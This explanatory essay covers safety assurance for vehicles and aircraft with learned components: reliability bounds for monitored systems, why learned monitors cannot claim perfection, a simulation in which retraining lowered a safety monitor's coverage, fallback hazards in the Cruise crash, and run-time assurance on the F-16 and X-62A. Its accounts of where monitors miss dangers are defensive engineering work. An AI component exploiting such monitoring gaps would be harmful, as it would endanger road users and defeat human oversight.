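1. The system fails only if A and B fail on the same demand.
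2. B can fail only if it is imperfect, so the probability of system failure is at most the probability that A fails and B is imperfect.
3. B is either perfect or imperfect for all demands alike. If p_A is known, learning that B is imperfect therefore reveals nothing about whether A will fail on this particular demand, and the two probabilities multiply.

The result is

P(system fails) ≤ p_A × p_B

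With p_A = 10⁻⁴ and p_B = 10⁻², the bound is 10⁻⁶. Hard cases can't invalidate it, because the second step already allows for an imperfect B that fails whenever A does.

A particular program is either perfect or imperfect, so Littlewood and Rushby define p_B as the share of imperfect programs among all those that comparable developers might have written for the same task with the same methods. The 10⁻⁶ is therefore an average. With 99 out of 100 of these programs the system never fails, and with the remaining one it may fail on one demand in 10,000. If a manufacturer installs the same program in every vehicle, its whole fleet gets one of these two outcomes.

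The evidence for a low p_B comes from a simple design, mathematical proof and tests without failures. One failure refutes the claim of perfection, and the developer must then replace the part. Littlewood and Rushby consider values from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁴ credible but acknowledge that nobody has experience in assessing them.

### From the reactor to a monitored vehicle

In the reactor, either system can act. In a vehicle with a monitor, one part drives all the time and the other intervenes when the first breaks a safety rule. Littlewood and Rushby adapt their bound to this design. The rate of dangerous failures per hour is at most

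M + F × p_B

where *F* is the failure rate of the part that drives, p_B is the probability that the monitor is imperfect, and *M* is the rate of failures caused by anything the two share, such as a sensor.

Suppose a learned detector's mistakes would cause 10⁻⁵ injuries per hour without a monitor, a hundred times the delivery vehicle's target. A monitor that shared nothing with the detector and had a p_B of 10⁻² would reduce the rate to 10⁻⁷, which just meets the target. But p_B can be that low only if the monitor very probably catches every dangerous mistake. Any failures from shared parts would put the vehicle over the target.

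An incident in February 2005 shows how a shared weakness can defeat a monitor. Two engines of an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London stopped because their feed tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The computer controlling the fuel pumps was giving correct commands, but a fault prevented them from reaching the pumps. A separate device monitored the fuel level, but the warning system ignored its alarm unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suspect that the designers chose this rule to avoid false alarms. They trace the failure to a flawed method of judging whether a fuel computer was healthy, which affected both the control of the pumps and the warning.

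### What if the assessor's estimates are wrong?

The bound p_A × p_B uses the true values of p_A and p_B, but an assessor has only beliefs about them, and doubt about one part can increase doubt about the other. If A fails unexpectedly in testing, for example, the assessor may suspect that the developers misunderstood the requirements for both parts.

Suppose the assessor is 90% sure that the requirements are right, in which case p_A is 10⁻⁴ and p_B is 10⁻². If they are wrong, p_A is 10⁻² and p_B is 0.5. The averages are then about 1.1 × 10⁻³ for p_A and 0.059 for p_B, and their product is 6.4 × 10⁻⁵. But the average of the bound p_A × p_B is 0.9 × 10⁻⁶ + 0.1 × 0.005, or about 5 × 10⁻⁴, which is about eight times as high.

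Littlewood and Rushby's remedy is to put all such doubts into one number, *C*, the probability that both parts share a basic flaw. They then assume that a system with such a flaw always fails:

P(system fails) ≤ C + (1 − C) × P_A × P_B

P_A and P_B are the assessor's average estimates if there is no shared flaw. With C = 10⁻⁵, P_A = 10⁻³ and P_B = 10⁻², the result is about 2 × 10⁻⁵. If P_B improves to 10⁻³, as in an example in Rushby's slides, the result only falls to 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. Improving the separate parts cannot bring it below C. Guidance for British nuclear plants recommends claiming no less than 10⁻⁵ for common causes.

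Whether 2 × 10⁻⁵ per demand is good enough depends on how often demands occur. To meet a target of 10⁻⁷ per hour, a system can have at most one demand every 200 hours. A reactor that needs an emergency shutdown twice a year is well within this limit, but a vehicle that has to brake for pedestrians several times an hour is far outside it.

Another rule works no matter how the assessor's beliefs depend on each other. Littlewood and Rushby quote a summary of it: "multiply the claims and add the doubts". If an assessor is 95% confident that p_A is below 10⁻⁴ and 90% confident that p_B is below 10⁻⁴, the chance that at least one claim is wrong is at most 5% + 10% = 15%. The assessor can therefore be 85% confident that the system's failure probability is below 10⁻⁸.

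The rule does not limit how bad the system may be if a claim is wrong. In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, an assessor is 95% confident that p_A is below 10⁻⁵ and 95% confident that p_B is below 10⁻². The average failure probability could still be about 5%, because the system could always fail in the 5% of cases where the claims are wrong. If the assessor is also certain that p_A is at most 10⁻³ and p_B at most 0.1, the average falls to about 5 × 10⁻⁶.

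### Quasi-perfect parts

Testing adds little to the belief that a part is perfect, because a part with a tiny failure probability would also pass nearly every test. Zhao and colleagues therefore introduce the idea of a quasi-perfect part, whose failure probability per demand is at most a small number ε. For a reactor protection system with two demands a year over 50 years, ε = 10⁻⁴ would give a 99% chance of no failure in its lifetime. If p_B is now the probability that B is not even quasi-perfect, the bound becomes

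P(system fails) ≤ ε(1 − p_B) + p_A × p_B

The first term covers a quasi-perfect B, since the system can't fail more often than B does. The second term again assumes that a worse B fails whenever A does. With ε = 10⁻⁷, p_A = 10⁻⁵ and p_B = 10⁻², the bound is 1.99 × 10⁻⁷. If the assessor is 95% confident in each of the values for p_A and p_B, the bound holds with at least 90% confidence.

Zhao and colleagues illustrate the effect of testing with numbers loosely based on an experiment by Knight and Leveson, in which 6 of 27 programs never failed in extensive tests. They set ε to 10⁻⁶. The upper bound on the probability that a program is not quasi-perfect is 74% after 100,000 failure-free tests and 0.014% after ten million. The upper bound on the probability that it is not strictly perfect is 76% in both cases.

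Ten million tests is a lot, however. By the 3/n rule, that many failure-free tests of B alone give an upper bound of 3 × 10⁻⁷ on its failure probability, and therefore on the system's, with 95% confidence. The longer calculation gives a bound of about 10⁻⁶ for the system, with 85% confidence. The two kinds of bound don't mean quite the same thing, but in this example the idea of quasi-perfection doesn't reduce the amount of testing.

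### Why a learned monitor cannot claim perfection

These methods need a second part that engineers can believe is perfect or nearly perfect. According to *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, any machine-learning model used on a real task is unlikely to meet this requirement, because failures are too easy to find. In the landing study, for example, the output monitor accepted four-fifths of the detector's errors.

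For such a monitor, p_B is 1, so the bound is p_A, the same as with no monitor. Quasi-perfection doesn't help, because ε would have to be so large that the bound would be useless. A learned monitor may still prevent many accidents, but engineers can find out how many only by testing it together with the component it monitors.

Even a conventional monitor can be perfect only with respect to the property it checks. A simple program may always brake when the measured gap falls below a limit, but the measured gap may differ from the real one. Littlewood and Rushby's claim of perfection therefore does not cover how well the property matches the real danger. That match varies from one demand to the next, so engineers have to estimate how often it fails.

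### Unnecessary interventions

A monitor also adds a new kind of failure, because it can intervene when nothing is wrong. Littlewood and Rushby limit the rate of such interventions with a similar formula, M₂ + F₂ × p₂. Here p₂ is the probability that the monitor is imperfect in this respect, F₂ is its rate of false interventions if it is, and M₂ covers shared causes. If c₁ is the cost of a missed danger and c₂ the cost of a false intervention, the total risk per hour is at most

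c₁(M + F × p_B) + c₂(M₂ + F₂ × p₂)

A monitor that intervenes more readily may reduce the first part of the sum and increase the second. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that p₂ may have to be as low as 10⁻⁶ if a false intervention can be dangerous. But if tests show that even an imperfect monitor would rarely intervene by mistake, with an F₂ of around 10⁻³, a p₂ of about 10⁻³ may be enough.

In May 1997, the pilots of an American Airlines Airbus A300 were trying to recover from a series of stalls when their instrument displays went blank. A monitor had treated any roll faster than 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data and triggered a reset, but the aircraft really was rolling that fast. The monitor worked as specified, so a low p₂ would not have prevented the reset.

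### A safer controller in a less safe vehicle

If the monitor is imperfect, engineers can use its measured coverage, the share *c* of the learned controller's crashes that it prevents, to calculate the vehicle's crash rate. If the controller would crash *r* times per kilometre by itself, the vehicle crashes r(1 − c) times per kilometre. Because *c* depends on which kinds of danger the controller causes, it may change when the controller learns something new, so updating only *r* may give the wrong crash rate.

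Suppose a controller causes 100 dangerous situations. In 80 of them, the monitor prevents 90% of the crashes, and in the 20 harder ones it prevents only 20%. This leaves 8 + 16 = 24 crashes. After more training, the controller causes only 20 of the easier situations but 30 of the harder ones, which leaves 2 + 24 = 26 crashes. The vehicle crashes slightly more often even though the controller causes half as many dangerous situations. If training had removed dangerous situations without adding any, the monitor's coverage could still have fallen, but the number of crashes could not have risen.

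In 2022, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli tested whether this happens in practice. They used trial and error to train a neural network to drive in the CARLA simulator, and saved it at five stages of training, which they called C1 to C5. Their monitor, which used no machine learning, tracked objects with lidar, estimated their relative speed and braked if the car got too close.

Each version of the controller drove 2,400 scenarios, covering 150 routes at four levels of traffic with four random variations each. The car first drove without the monitor until it crashed or reached its destination. The researchers then replayed the controller's recorded actions and let the monitor brake only in the last two seconds before a crash. They counted earlier alarms as false but did not let them slow the car, because braking early might have kept it from reaching the dangerous situation they wanted to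 test.

Training made the controller much safer by itself. In the lightest traffic, C1 crashed 0.95 times per kilometre and C5 only 0.29 times, although C3 was worse than C2. But the monitor's coverage was 76% for C1 and C2 and only 57% for C5. These are the crashes per kilometre for C2 and C5, the two safest versions:

| Traffic | C2 alone | C5 alone | C2 with monitor | C5 with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
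| 30 pedestrians, 15 vehicles | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.120 | 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.130 | 0.147 |
| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.173 | 0.204 |
| Twice as many of both | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.192 | 0.220 |

At every level of traffic, C5 crashed less often than C2 without the monitor but more often with it. With twice the vehicles, C5 crashed 26% less often than C2 without the monitor. But the monitor failed to prevent 40% of C5's crashes, compared with 25% of C2's, so C5 crashed 18% more often when the monitor was used. If engineers had assumed that the monitor's coverage was the same for both, they would have predicted an average of 0.107 crashes per kilometre for C5 with the monitor across the four traffic levels, 39% below the actual figure of 0.174.

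The published results don't include margins of error. Each version could crash at most 600 times at each level of traffic, so the 4% difference in the lightest traffic could easily be due to chance. The fall in coverage is much larger and appears at all four levels, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

These results don't establish how common the effect is in real cars, because the simulated car was far too immature. Even with the monitor, it crashed every five to eight kilometres in the runs with C2 and C5. The monitor also raised false alarms in 0.4% to 1% of the time steps in which the car was safe. At ten steps a second, that is one false alarm every 10 to 25 seconds on average, although several in a row may have had the same cause. A real car would have braked for them, perhaps causing other accidents that the study left out. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli present their results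 as proof that the effect exists, and conclude that one can't assume it is rare when arguing that a system is safe.

They recommend assessing the controller and the monitor together after every change to the learned part, which makes each software update expensive. A perfect monitor would avoid this problem because it would catch every dangerous mistake that any controller made. After retraining, engineers could keep the same p_B in the Littlewood and Rushby bound and would need only the controller's new failure rate.

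Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with a more mature controller, but later papers report related problems. *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency* (2026) changed the vehicle but kept the old safety shield. Collisions occurred mainly when the vehicle was heavy or had weak brakes, and updating the shield's parameters eliminated them. In software agents, *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026) found updates that were safe individually but produced unsafe behaviour together. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) recommends testing safeguards both separately and together, because one shared failure can disable several of them.

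Tests also need to include the response to an alarm, because an alarm is useful only if an effective response is still possible. *RESCUE* (2026) therefore evaluates each robot monitor together with the action it triggers. Its experiments were all simulated, and in all 262 failures the robot ran out of time, so the results are little evidence about physical harm.

### Adding up risk over situations

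The controller's failure rate and the monitor's coverage are both averages over the situations the vehicle encounters. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) defines a learned model's failure probability as the share of wrong answers over an endless series of inputs, where each kind of input appears as often as it does in operation. A vehicle's overall failure rate is likewise the average of its rates in different situations, weighted by the share of driving time spent in each.

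Suppose the safety target is 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour. A vehicle with fixed worst-case rules spends 90% of its time in easy situations and 10% in hard ones. Its dangerous failure rate is 10⁻⁹ per hour in easy situations and 10⁻⁸ in hard ones, so its overall rate is 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁸ = 1.9 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, less than a fifth of the target.

Dynamic risk management can use this difference to improve performance by letting the vehicle drive faster in easy situations until the rate there is also 10⁻⁸. The overall rate then rises to exactly 10⁻⁸, which meets the target but leaves no margin for wrong estimates. If the real rate in hard situations is twice the estimate, the adaptive vehicle's overall rate is 1.1 × 10⁻⁸, which exceeds the target, while the worst-case vehicle's is 2.9 × 10⁻⁹, still well below it.

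Mistaking a hard situation for an easy one can have a larger effect. Suppose the rate is 10⁻⁶ per hour when the vehicle drives through a hard situation at the speed it would use in an easy one. If the vehicle does this for 1% of its driving time, this error adds 10⁻⁸ per hour and roughly doubles the total.

Limiting the rate to 10⁻⁸ in every situation keeps the overall rate at or below 10⁻⁸ however the vehicle divides its time. Developers then don't have to predict how often it will drive past schools or through fog, but they still have to know the risk in each case. They can add a margin by setting the limit in every situation to 5 × 10⁻⁹. The vehicle then meets the target even if all the real rates are twice the estimates. With this margin, the vehicle has to drive more cautiously in hard situations than the worst-case vehicle did.

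A system can meet an overall target while exceeding it in some situations. A vehicle with a failure rate of 5 × 10⁻⁸ for the 10% of its time in hard situations and 10⁻⁹ otherwise would meet the target, with an overall rate of 5.9 × 10⁻⁹. But if the hard situations were streets near schools, the children there would face five times the target rate. Trapp's principle that no group of road users should face more risk than today could rule this out.

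### The quantitative risk norm

A single target also treats a bruise and a death alike if both count as dangerous failures. Warg, Johansson and colleagues (2020), in *The Quantitative Risk Norm*, propose a separate limit for each level of harm, which they call a consequence class. The classes can range from frightening a pedestrian to killing one. Developers then divide all possible incidents into types, such as collisions with a pedestrian or cyclist at below 10 km/h, and set a maximum frequency for each type. For every consequence class *j*, the contributions from all incident types *k* must add up to less than the limit:

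Σ f_jk < L_j

where f_jk is how often incidents of type *k* lead to consequence *j*, and L_j is the limit for that consequence.

Suppose the limits per hour are 10⁻⁶ for light injuries, 10⁻⁷ for moderate ones and 10⁻⁸ for deaths. In an example by Warg and colleagues, 70% of the slow collisions cause light injuries and 30% moderate ones. For collisions at 10 to 70 km/h, assume shares of 20% light injuries, 50% moderate ones and 30% deaths:

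| Collision speed | Allowed collisions per hour | Light injuries | Moderate injuries | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10 km/h | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 6 × 10⁻⁸ | 0 |
| 10 to 70 km/h | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 1 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Total | – | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 8.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ |

The totals for injuries are within their limits, but the total for deaths is 50% too high. The developers therefore have to reduce the allowed frequency of the faster collisions to about 3.3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. Each line of the table then becomes a safety goal.

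This approach suits vehicles that adapt to their situation. ISO 26262 treats exposure as a given, but an automated vehicle influences which situations it gets into, for example by slowing down before a crossing so that it rarely has to brake hard. The norm limits only how often each outcome may occur, so the vehicle can use any sufficiently reliable information about the road, the weather and its own brakes to stay within those limits. Developers also don't need a complete list of situations, because they define the incident types so that every possible incident belongs to exactly one type.

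All causes of failure count towards the same limit, including programming errors, broken hardware and detectors that misjudge a scene. Warg and colleagues see this as an improvement on integrity levels. Under ISO 26262, a safety goal rated ASIL A could in theory depend on thousands of software elements also rated ASIL A, even though each one adds to the chance of failure. Warg and colleagues also expect that several redundant sensing systems with modest failure rates could together meet a strict limit, but developers can claim this only if they know how often the systems fail together.

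Under the norm, a vehicle could stay within its limit for deaths even if it killed only children because they were harder to detect. Warg and colleagues say this would hardly be acceptable, so developers have to consider who is harmed when they divide up the allowance. They admit that the norm may seem controversial because it in effect allows a vehicle to kill and injure a certain number of people per operating hour, but reply that integrity levels already imply such numbers without stating them. They don't propose any actual limits, and expect society and customers to decide how much risk is acceptable.

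## What happens when stepping in is itself costly or dangerous?

When a monitor rejects the untrusted component, the machine has to do something else, and how safe that is depends on the machine. A robot arm can usually stop, which may spoil a workpiece but rarely hurts anyone. If a car stops in the middle of a motorway, the cars behind may hit it, and an aircraft in flight cannot stop.

Engineers call a system fail-safe if a failure leaves it in a state where it can do no harm, usually because it switches off. Fraunhofer IKS notes that an emergency shutdown can return a factory to a safe state but won't necessarily make an autonomous car safe. Its researchers also want engineers to define several levels of escalation, so that a fault might only slow a vehicle down or shut down one area of a production line.

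A fail-operational system keeps working after a failure, perhaps less well or only for a limited time. The Boeing 777 can do this because it has a secondary controller. How reliable a backup must be depends on how long the machine needs it. If a backup fails once in 10,000 hours, the chance that it fails during the 30 seconds a car needs to leave the motorway is less than one in a million. The chance rises to 3 in 10,000 over the three hours an aircraft might need to reach an airport.

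A driverless car that can't finish its trip needs to work only until it reaches a minimal-risk condition. This is a stable state, normally a standstill, in which the risk of a crash is as low as the car can make it in the circumstances. Stopping in the lane may be enough on a quiet street, but on a motorway the car should try to reach the hard shoulder or an exit.

### The Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi braked hard but still hit her before coming to a stop. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 6 m at up to 12 km/h.

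Exponent, an engineering firm that investigated the crash for Cruise, found that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact. The car therefore tried to leave the traffic lane to reach a minimal-risk condition, when it should have stayed where it was. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash. In November, Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change how they responded after a collision.

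Pulling over is a sensible fallback after many collisions because it gets the car out of traffic. But the Simplex proof holds only if the trusted controller is safe from every state in which it might take over, and pulling over is not safe with a person under the car. The taxi's software didn't detect that someone was there.

A more cautious rule would keep the car still after any collision unless there was evidence that moving was safe, just as a ConSert treats an unknown value as an unmet condition. The best default depends on the road, because this rule mostly causes traffic jams in a city but could leave a damaged car standing in fast traffic on a motorway.

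The crash shows that a fallback can injure someone when the vehicle misjudges its situation, but not how often this happens. Cruise's software also did not implement Trapp's approach.

### When the monitor brakes for nothing

In the earlier examples, unnecessary interventions reduced availability. The simulated robot arm finished fewer tasks, and the landing monitors rejected many correct outputs. In traffic, unnecessary interventions can also cause accidents.

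Suppose two cars are driving at 108 km/h, 30 m apart, and the front car's monitor mistakes a plastic bag for an obstacle and brakes at 8 m/s². If the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard, the rear car hits the front car while going 43 km/h faster. If the front car had braked at only 3 m/s², the driver behind could have avoided the collision by braking at 3.4 m/s².

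Let *p* be the probability that an obstacle is real, *H* the average number of injuries if the car ignores a real one, and *h* the average number that hard braking causes. If braking always prevents the collision with the obstacle, it reduces the expected number of injuries only when

pH > h

With *H* = 0.5 and *h* = 0.01 in dense motorway traffic, *p* must be above 2% to justify stepping in. On an empty road, where *h* might be 0.0001, a probability of 0.02% is enough. A vehicle that assesses risk during operation should therefore also assess the risk of its fallback, for example by measuring the distance to the car behind.

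People may also stop using a machine that interrupts them too often. Fraunhofer's *On the road with autonomous vehicles fast and safe* calls this a key challenge in bringing autonomous systems to market, since safety measures that limit speed and comfort too much reduce acceptance. Premature interventions and false alarms in aircraft can disrupt pilots and reduce their trust in the system, according to *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025).

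### The safety-player and the counter-player

In *Safety-Counter-Player*, Trapp, Herd and Frank (2025) propose dividing the work between two parts. The safety-player has no task except safety and intervenes only as a last resort. The counter-player tries to make the journey fast and comfortable while avoiding situations in which the safety-player would have to intervene. It can use AI because it is outside the safety-critical path, the parts that must work for the car to be safe.

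Trapp would leave comfort to the counter-player and have the safety-player consider only what is physically possible. This could give the counter-player much more freedom. In Trapp's slides, the braking distance on a dry road is 24.1 m with comfortable braking and 9.6 m with the hardest braking possible, so a monitor that assumes comfortable braking takes over 14.5 m earlier than physically necessary.

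Within those 14.5 m, the counter-player can rely on predictions. A human driver often expects a pedestrian walking towards the kerb to stop there, and drives on ready to brake. Trapp wants the AI to do something similar by estimating what the pedestrian intends, how likely that is, and what the car could still do if the estimate were wrong.

The counter-player can also use data from other vehicles or the cloud. *Leveraging External Hazard Data to Safeguard Automated Driving System* explains that safety-critical functions make little use of such data because it can be uncertain, late, incomplete or temporarily unavailable. If the counter-player gets a warning about a broken-down truck, it can slow the car early. Without the warning, the car approaches the truck as it would have anyway, and the safety-player can still brake.

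To avoid an intervention, the counter-player has to know when one is getting close. The safety-player therefore reports an alertness value between 0 and 1 instead of only switching between "safe" and "brake". Suppose the value rises evenly from 0 at a gap of 24.1 m to 1 at 9.6 m. For a car that continues towards a stationary obstacle at 50 km/h, it would be:

| Gap | Alertness | Braking needed to stop in time |
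|---|---|---|
| 24.1 m | 0 | 4.0 m/s² |
| 20 m | 0.28 | 4.8 m/s² |
| 15 m | 0.63 | 6.4 m/s² |
| 12 m | 0.83 | 8.0 m/s² |
| 9.6 m | 1 | 10.0 m/s² |

The counter-player might start to slow down when the value reaches 0.2, while fairly gentle braking is still enough. If it ignores the value, the safety-player brakes fully at 1.

A real safety-player would have to act earlier than at 9.6 m to allow for wet roads and the delay before the brakes respond. It also has to detect the obstacle without relying on the counter-player's AI, so the limits of lidar with simple rules apply again.

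Trapp says the counter-player must still be highly reliable. To see why, suppose one emergency braking in 10,000 injures someone. To keep these injuries below 10⁻⁷ per hour, the safety-player may brake at most once in 1,000 hours. Engineers could show this with 95% confidence by driving about 3,000 hours without an intervention, far less than the 30 million hours needed to test the target directly. They would also need evidence for the one-in-10,000 figure, such as 30,000 emergency brakings without an injury.

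The safety argument therefore still depends partly on the counter-player. If a software update made the counter-player trigger the brakes ten times as often, the car would exceed the limit even if the safety-player worked correctly every time.

### Automatic recovery in the F-16

US Air Force fighters have used last-moment interventions for years. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) prevents crashes in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground, for instance after losing consciousness in a tight turn. It uses GPS and a digital terrain map, and starts a recovery at the last instant if it predicts a collision (Wetsig, *Congressional report commends AFRL for life-saving collision avoidance technology*). It then rolls the wings level and pulls the aircraft up (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026, *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*).

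Fighter pilots often dive and fly low on purpose, so a cautious system would constantly interrupt them. The designers therefore required Auto GCAS to be "nuisance-free". *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) defines this as intervening only after a pilot who was aware of the danger would already have acted. Engineers measure this by the time left before a recovery would come too late. If the recovery began with no time left, the aircraft would just scrape the ground. A 1995 study measured when pilots felt that an aggressive recovery should begin, which led to a limit of 1.5 seconds.

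An intervention counts as nuisance-free if it starts less than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which recovery would still work. In a dive that loses 100 m of height per second, the system should therefore start the recovery no more than about 150 m above the lowest height at which it would still work. This leaves little room for errors in the map, the position or the predicted path.

Air Combat Command reports that testing ended in 2010 after 103 flights and 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. If the recoveries were independent, the 95% upper bound on the failure probability is about 0.18% per recovery. The Air Force introduced the system on F-16s in 2014. Wetsig reported that it had saved ten aircraft and 11 pilots, most recently in July 2020. The Air Force Research Laboratory's undated page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives a later total of 11 aircraft and 12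 pilots. *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (Air Education and Training Command, May 2026) described the system as still being expanded and upgraded.

These are strong results for an automatic takeover, but they are only an analogy for AI. The untrusted controller is a human pilot, and the recovery system can find the ground without machine learning because terrain doesn't move and can be mapped in advance. The count of saves also doesn't include how often the system failed to prevent a crash or intervened needlessly.

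Collisions with other aircraft are harder to prevent because no map shows where those aircraft are. According to Wetsig, the laboratory had successfully flight-tested a system against both kinds of collision in 2017, but the Air Force could not introduce it because aircraft had no suitable data link for exchanging their positions. Here too, the system could take over late, but only if it had reliable information about what to avoid.

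### Safeguards on the X-62A

The X-62A VISTA is a modified F-16 that the US Air Force uses to test experimental flight controls, including learned ones. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network*, analysed a proposed test in which a neural network would fly either this aircraft or a specially equipped Learjet into formation with a crewed one. The aircraft would have three safeguards against the network's mistakes:

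- A filter changes the network's commands as little as possible to prevent a collision or keep the aircraft inside the test area.
- Safety trips switch off both the network and the filter if the aircraft exceeds set limits, and restore its ordinary flight controls.
- A human safety pilot on board can take control at any time.

The limits are narrower than what the aircraft can do, so the safety pilot has room to recover after the aircraft trips one. Hobbs and colleagues also restricted the operating conditions to daylight, good visibility and a fixed range of altitudes. If other traffic came close, the safety pilot would take over. Engineers could begin with a simulated lead aircraft, so that the learned pilot would have no real lead aircraft to collide with.

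Their method treats an intervention as a possible cause of accidents. For each command, engineers ask whether it could be dangerous to give it, not give it, give it too early or too late, or stop it too soon or continue it too long. For the Cruise taxi, the first question would be when pulling over is dangerous.

Singletary and colleagues tested a different filter on the X-62A itself. Their system, Guardrails, repeatedly calculates what would happen if the aircraft started a backup manoeuvre, such as a return to level flight, from its current state. The closer that manoeuvre would come to breaking a limit, the more weight the system gives it over the pilot's command. With a weight λ between 0 and 1, the aircraft receives

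u = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command

Suppose the pilot pushes the nose down at 8 degrees per second, while the backup would raise it at 4. With λ = 0.25, the nose still drops at 5 degrees per second. With λ = 0.75, it rises at 1 degree per second. λ resembles Trapp's alertness value, but it changes the command directly, whereas the alertness value lets the counter-player select its response.

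In 14 test scenarios over five flights, Guardrails kept the aircraft within its limits on altitude, g-forces and position, even when the pilot tried to break them. This was a demanding test, but if the scenarios were independent, 14 successes would still be consistent with a failure rate of up to 19%, at 95% confidence. A neural network could also produce command patterns that no human pilot would try.

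Learned pilots have also flown the aircraft, including in mock dogfights against a crewed F-16 in 2023. DARPA, the US defence research agency that ran the programme, reported that the safety pilots on board never had to switch the AI off during them. In February 2026, AIAA's *Air Force Demonstrates Missile Evasion Using Onboard Tactical AI* (2026) relayed a report that AI on an experimental fighter had evaded a simulated missile. These flights directly test an untrusted learned pilot behind safeguards. They provide less evidence about how safe the aircraft would be without a person on board, because the last safeguard was a trained pilot with the authority to take over.

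### Waymo's freeway suspension

A vehicle can also avoid a dangerous fallback by staying out of places where it might need one. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, kept its vehicles off freeways in November 2026, but only after a regulator intervened.

Some Waymo cars drove past signs closing a ramp and into construction zones, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. Waymo paused freeway trips in May, and KPRC AM 950's *Waymo Resumes Freeway Operations After Software Fix* (2026) reported in July that they had resumed after an update to how the cars recognise scenes and choose routes. But *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November.

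On 11 November, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, partly because one had tried to get around police vehicles holding back traffic (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). Waymo then paused all its driverless freeway trips in the US, which it had offered in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Service on city streets continued, with more than half a million rides a week.

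Waymo also recalled 4,488 vehicles. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), it was still working on a permanent remedy and kept the cars off freeways in the meantime. This works because Waymo can reliably identify freeways from a map, whereas the cars could not reliably recognise closed lanes. The restriction also rules out all the freeway driving that would have been safe.

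The closed-lane incidents caused no collisions or injuries, but this is weak evidence that such incidents are safe. With 11 independent incidents, the probability of injury per incident could still be as high as 24%, at 95% confidence.

Waymo's overall figures are much stronger. Sataua reports that in more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, the company counted 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than comparable human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, cautions that the software and vehicles keep changing, so many of those miles may be weak evidence of how safe the current ones are.

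An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found fewer crashes. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* reports that Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles over about 50 million driverless miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reports that the reduction varied by city, from 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles to 35% in San Francisco.

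At an average speed of 25 mph (40 km/h), Waymo's rate in that study is about 3 × 10⁻⁵ crashes per hour, or about 300 times the car target of 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because many crashes are minor or another driver's fault. But a car can be considerably safer than human drivers even if no one has shown that it meets such a target.

None of these averages shows whether the cars were safe near freeway construction, so California and Waymo could restrict freeway driving without contradicting the company's good overall record.

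The suspension is only an analogy for dynamic risk management, not a test of it, because people noticed a pattern over several weeks and changed the operating conditions for the whole fleet. A car managing its own risk would have had to detect that it might be approaching a closed lane, and slow down or leave the freeway before reaching the workers.

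## Do safety standards and the law accept this kind of argument?

A manufacturer usually has to convince an assessor or a public authority that a machine is safe, and both rely heavily on published standards. Most of these standards predate the use of machine learning in safety-critical systems. *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, from KAN, a German commission on workplace safety and standardisation, found in 2022 that IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics and software, had no usable guidance on AI. But the older standards do allow a manufacturer to use a part that nobody can verify, as long as safety does not depend on it.

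### Giving the AI component no safety credit

ISO 26262 lets developers split a strict safety requirement between two parts if each part can meet it alone and the two are sufficiently independent. This is called ASIL decomposition. A level D requirement can become a pair of requirements at levels C and A, B and B, or D and ordinary quality management. If A to D count as 1 to 4 and quality management as 0, each pair adds up to the original level.

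The last pair suits an AI component because even level A would require developers to check the component's software against written requirements, and a learned detector has none that are precise enough. Suppose the delivery vehicle must not hit a stationary obstacle in its path, and this requirement has level D. Developers can then build the learned driver under ordinary quality management, and build the lidar, its simple rules and the braking controller to level D. The safety argument must hold even if the learned driver fails at any moment.

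The two parts are independent only if no single cause can make both fail and a failure in one cannot spread to the other. In the delivery vehicle, a shared power supply could stop both computers. If both programs run on one chip, the learned driver could use up the braking controller's computing time, so the hypervisor that separates them also needs level D. Both parts use the same brakes, so the brakes need level D too, and the safety command must take priority. Decomposition does not change the limit on random hardware faults.

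Decomposition works only for requirements that the conventional part can meet alone. The lidar can meet the requirement to stop at a tall obstacle by itself, but not the requirement to slow down near children, because it can't distinguish a child from a lamp post.

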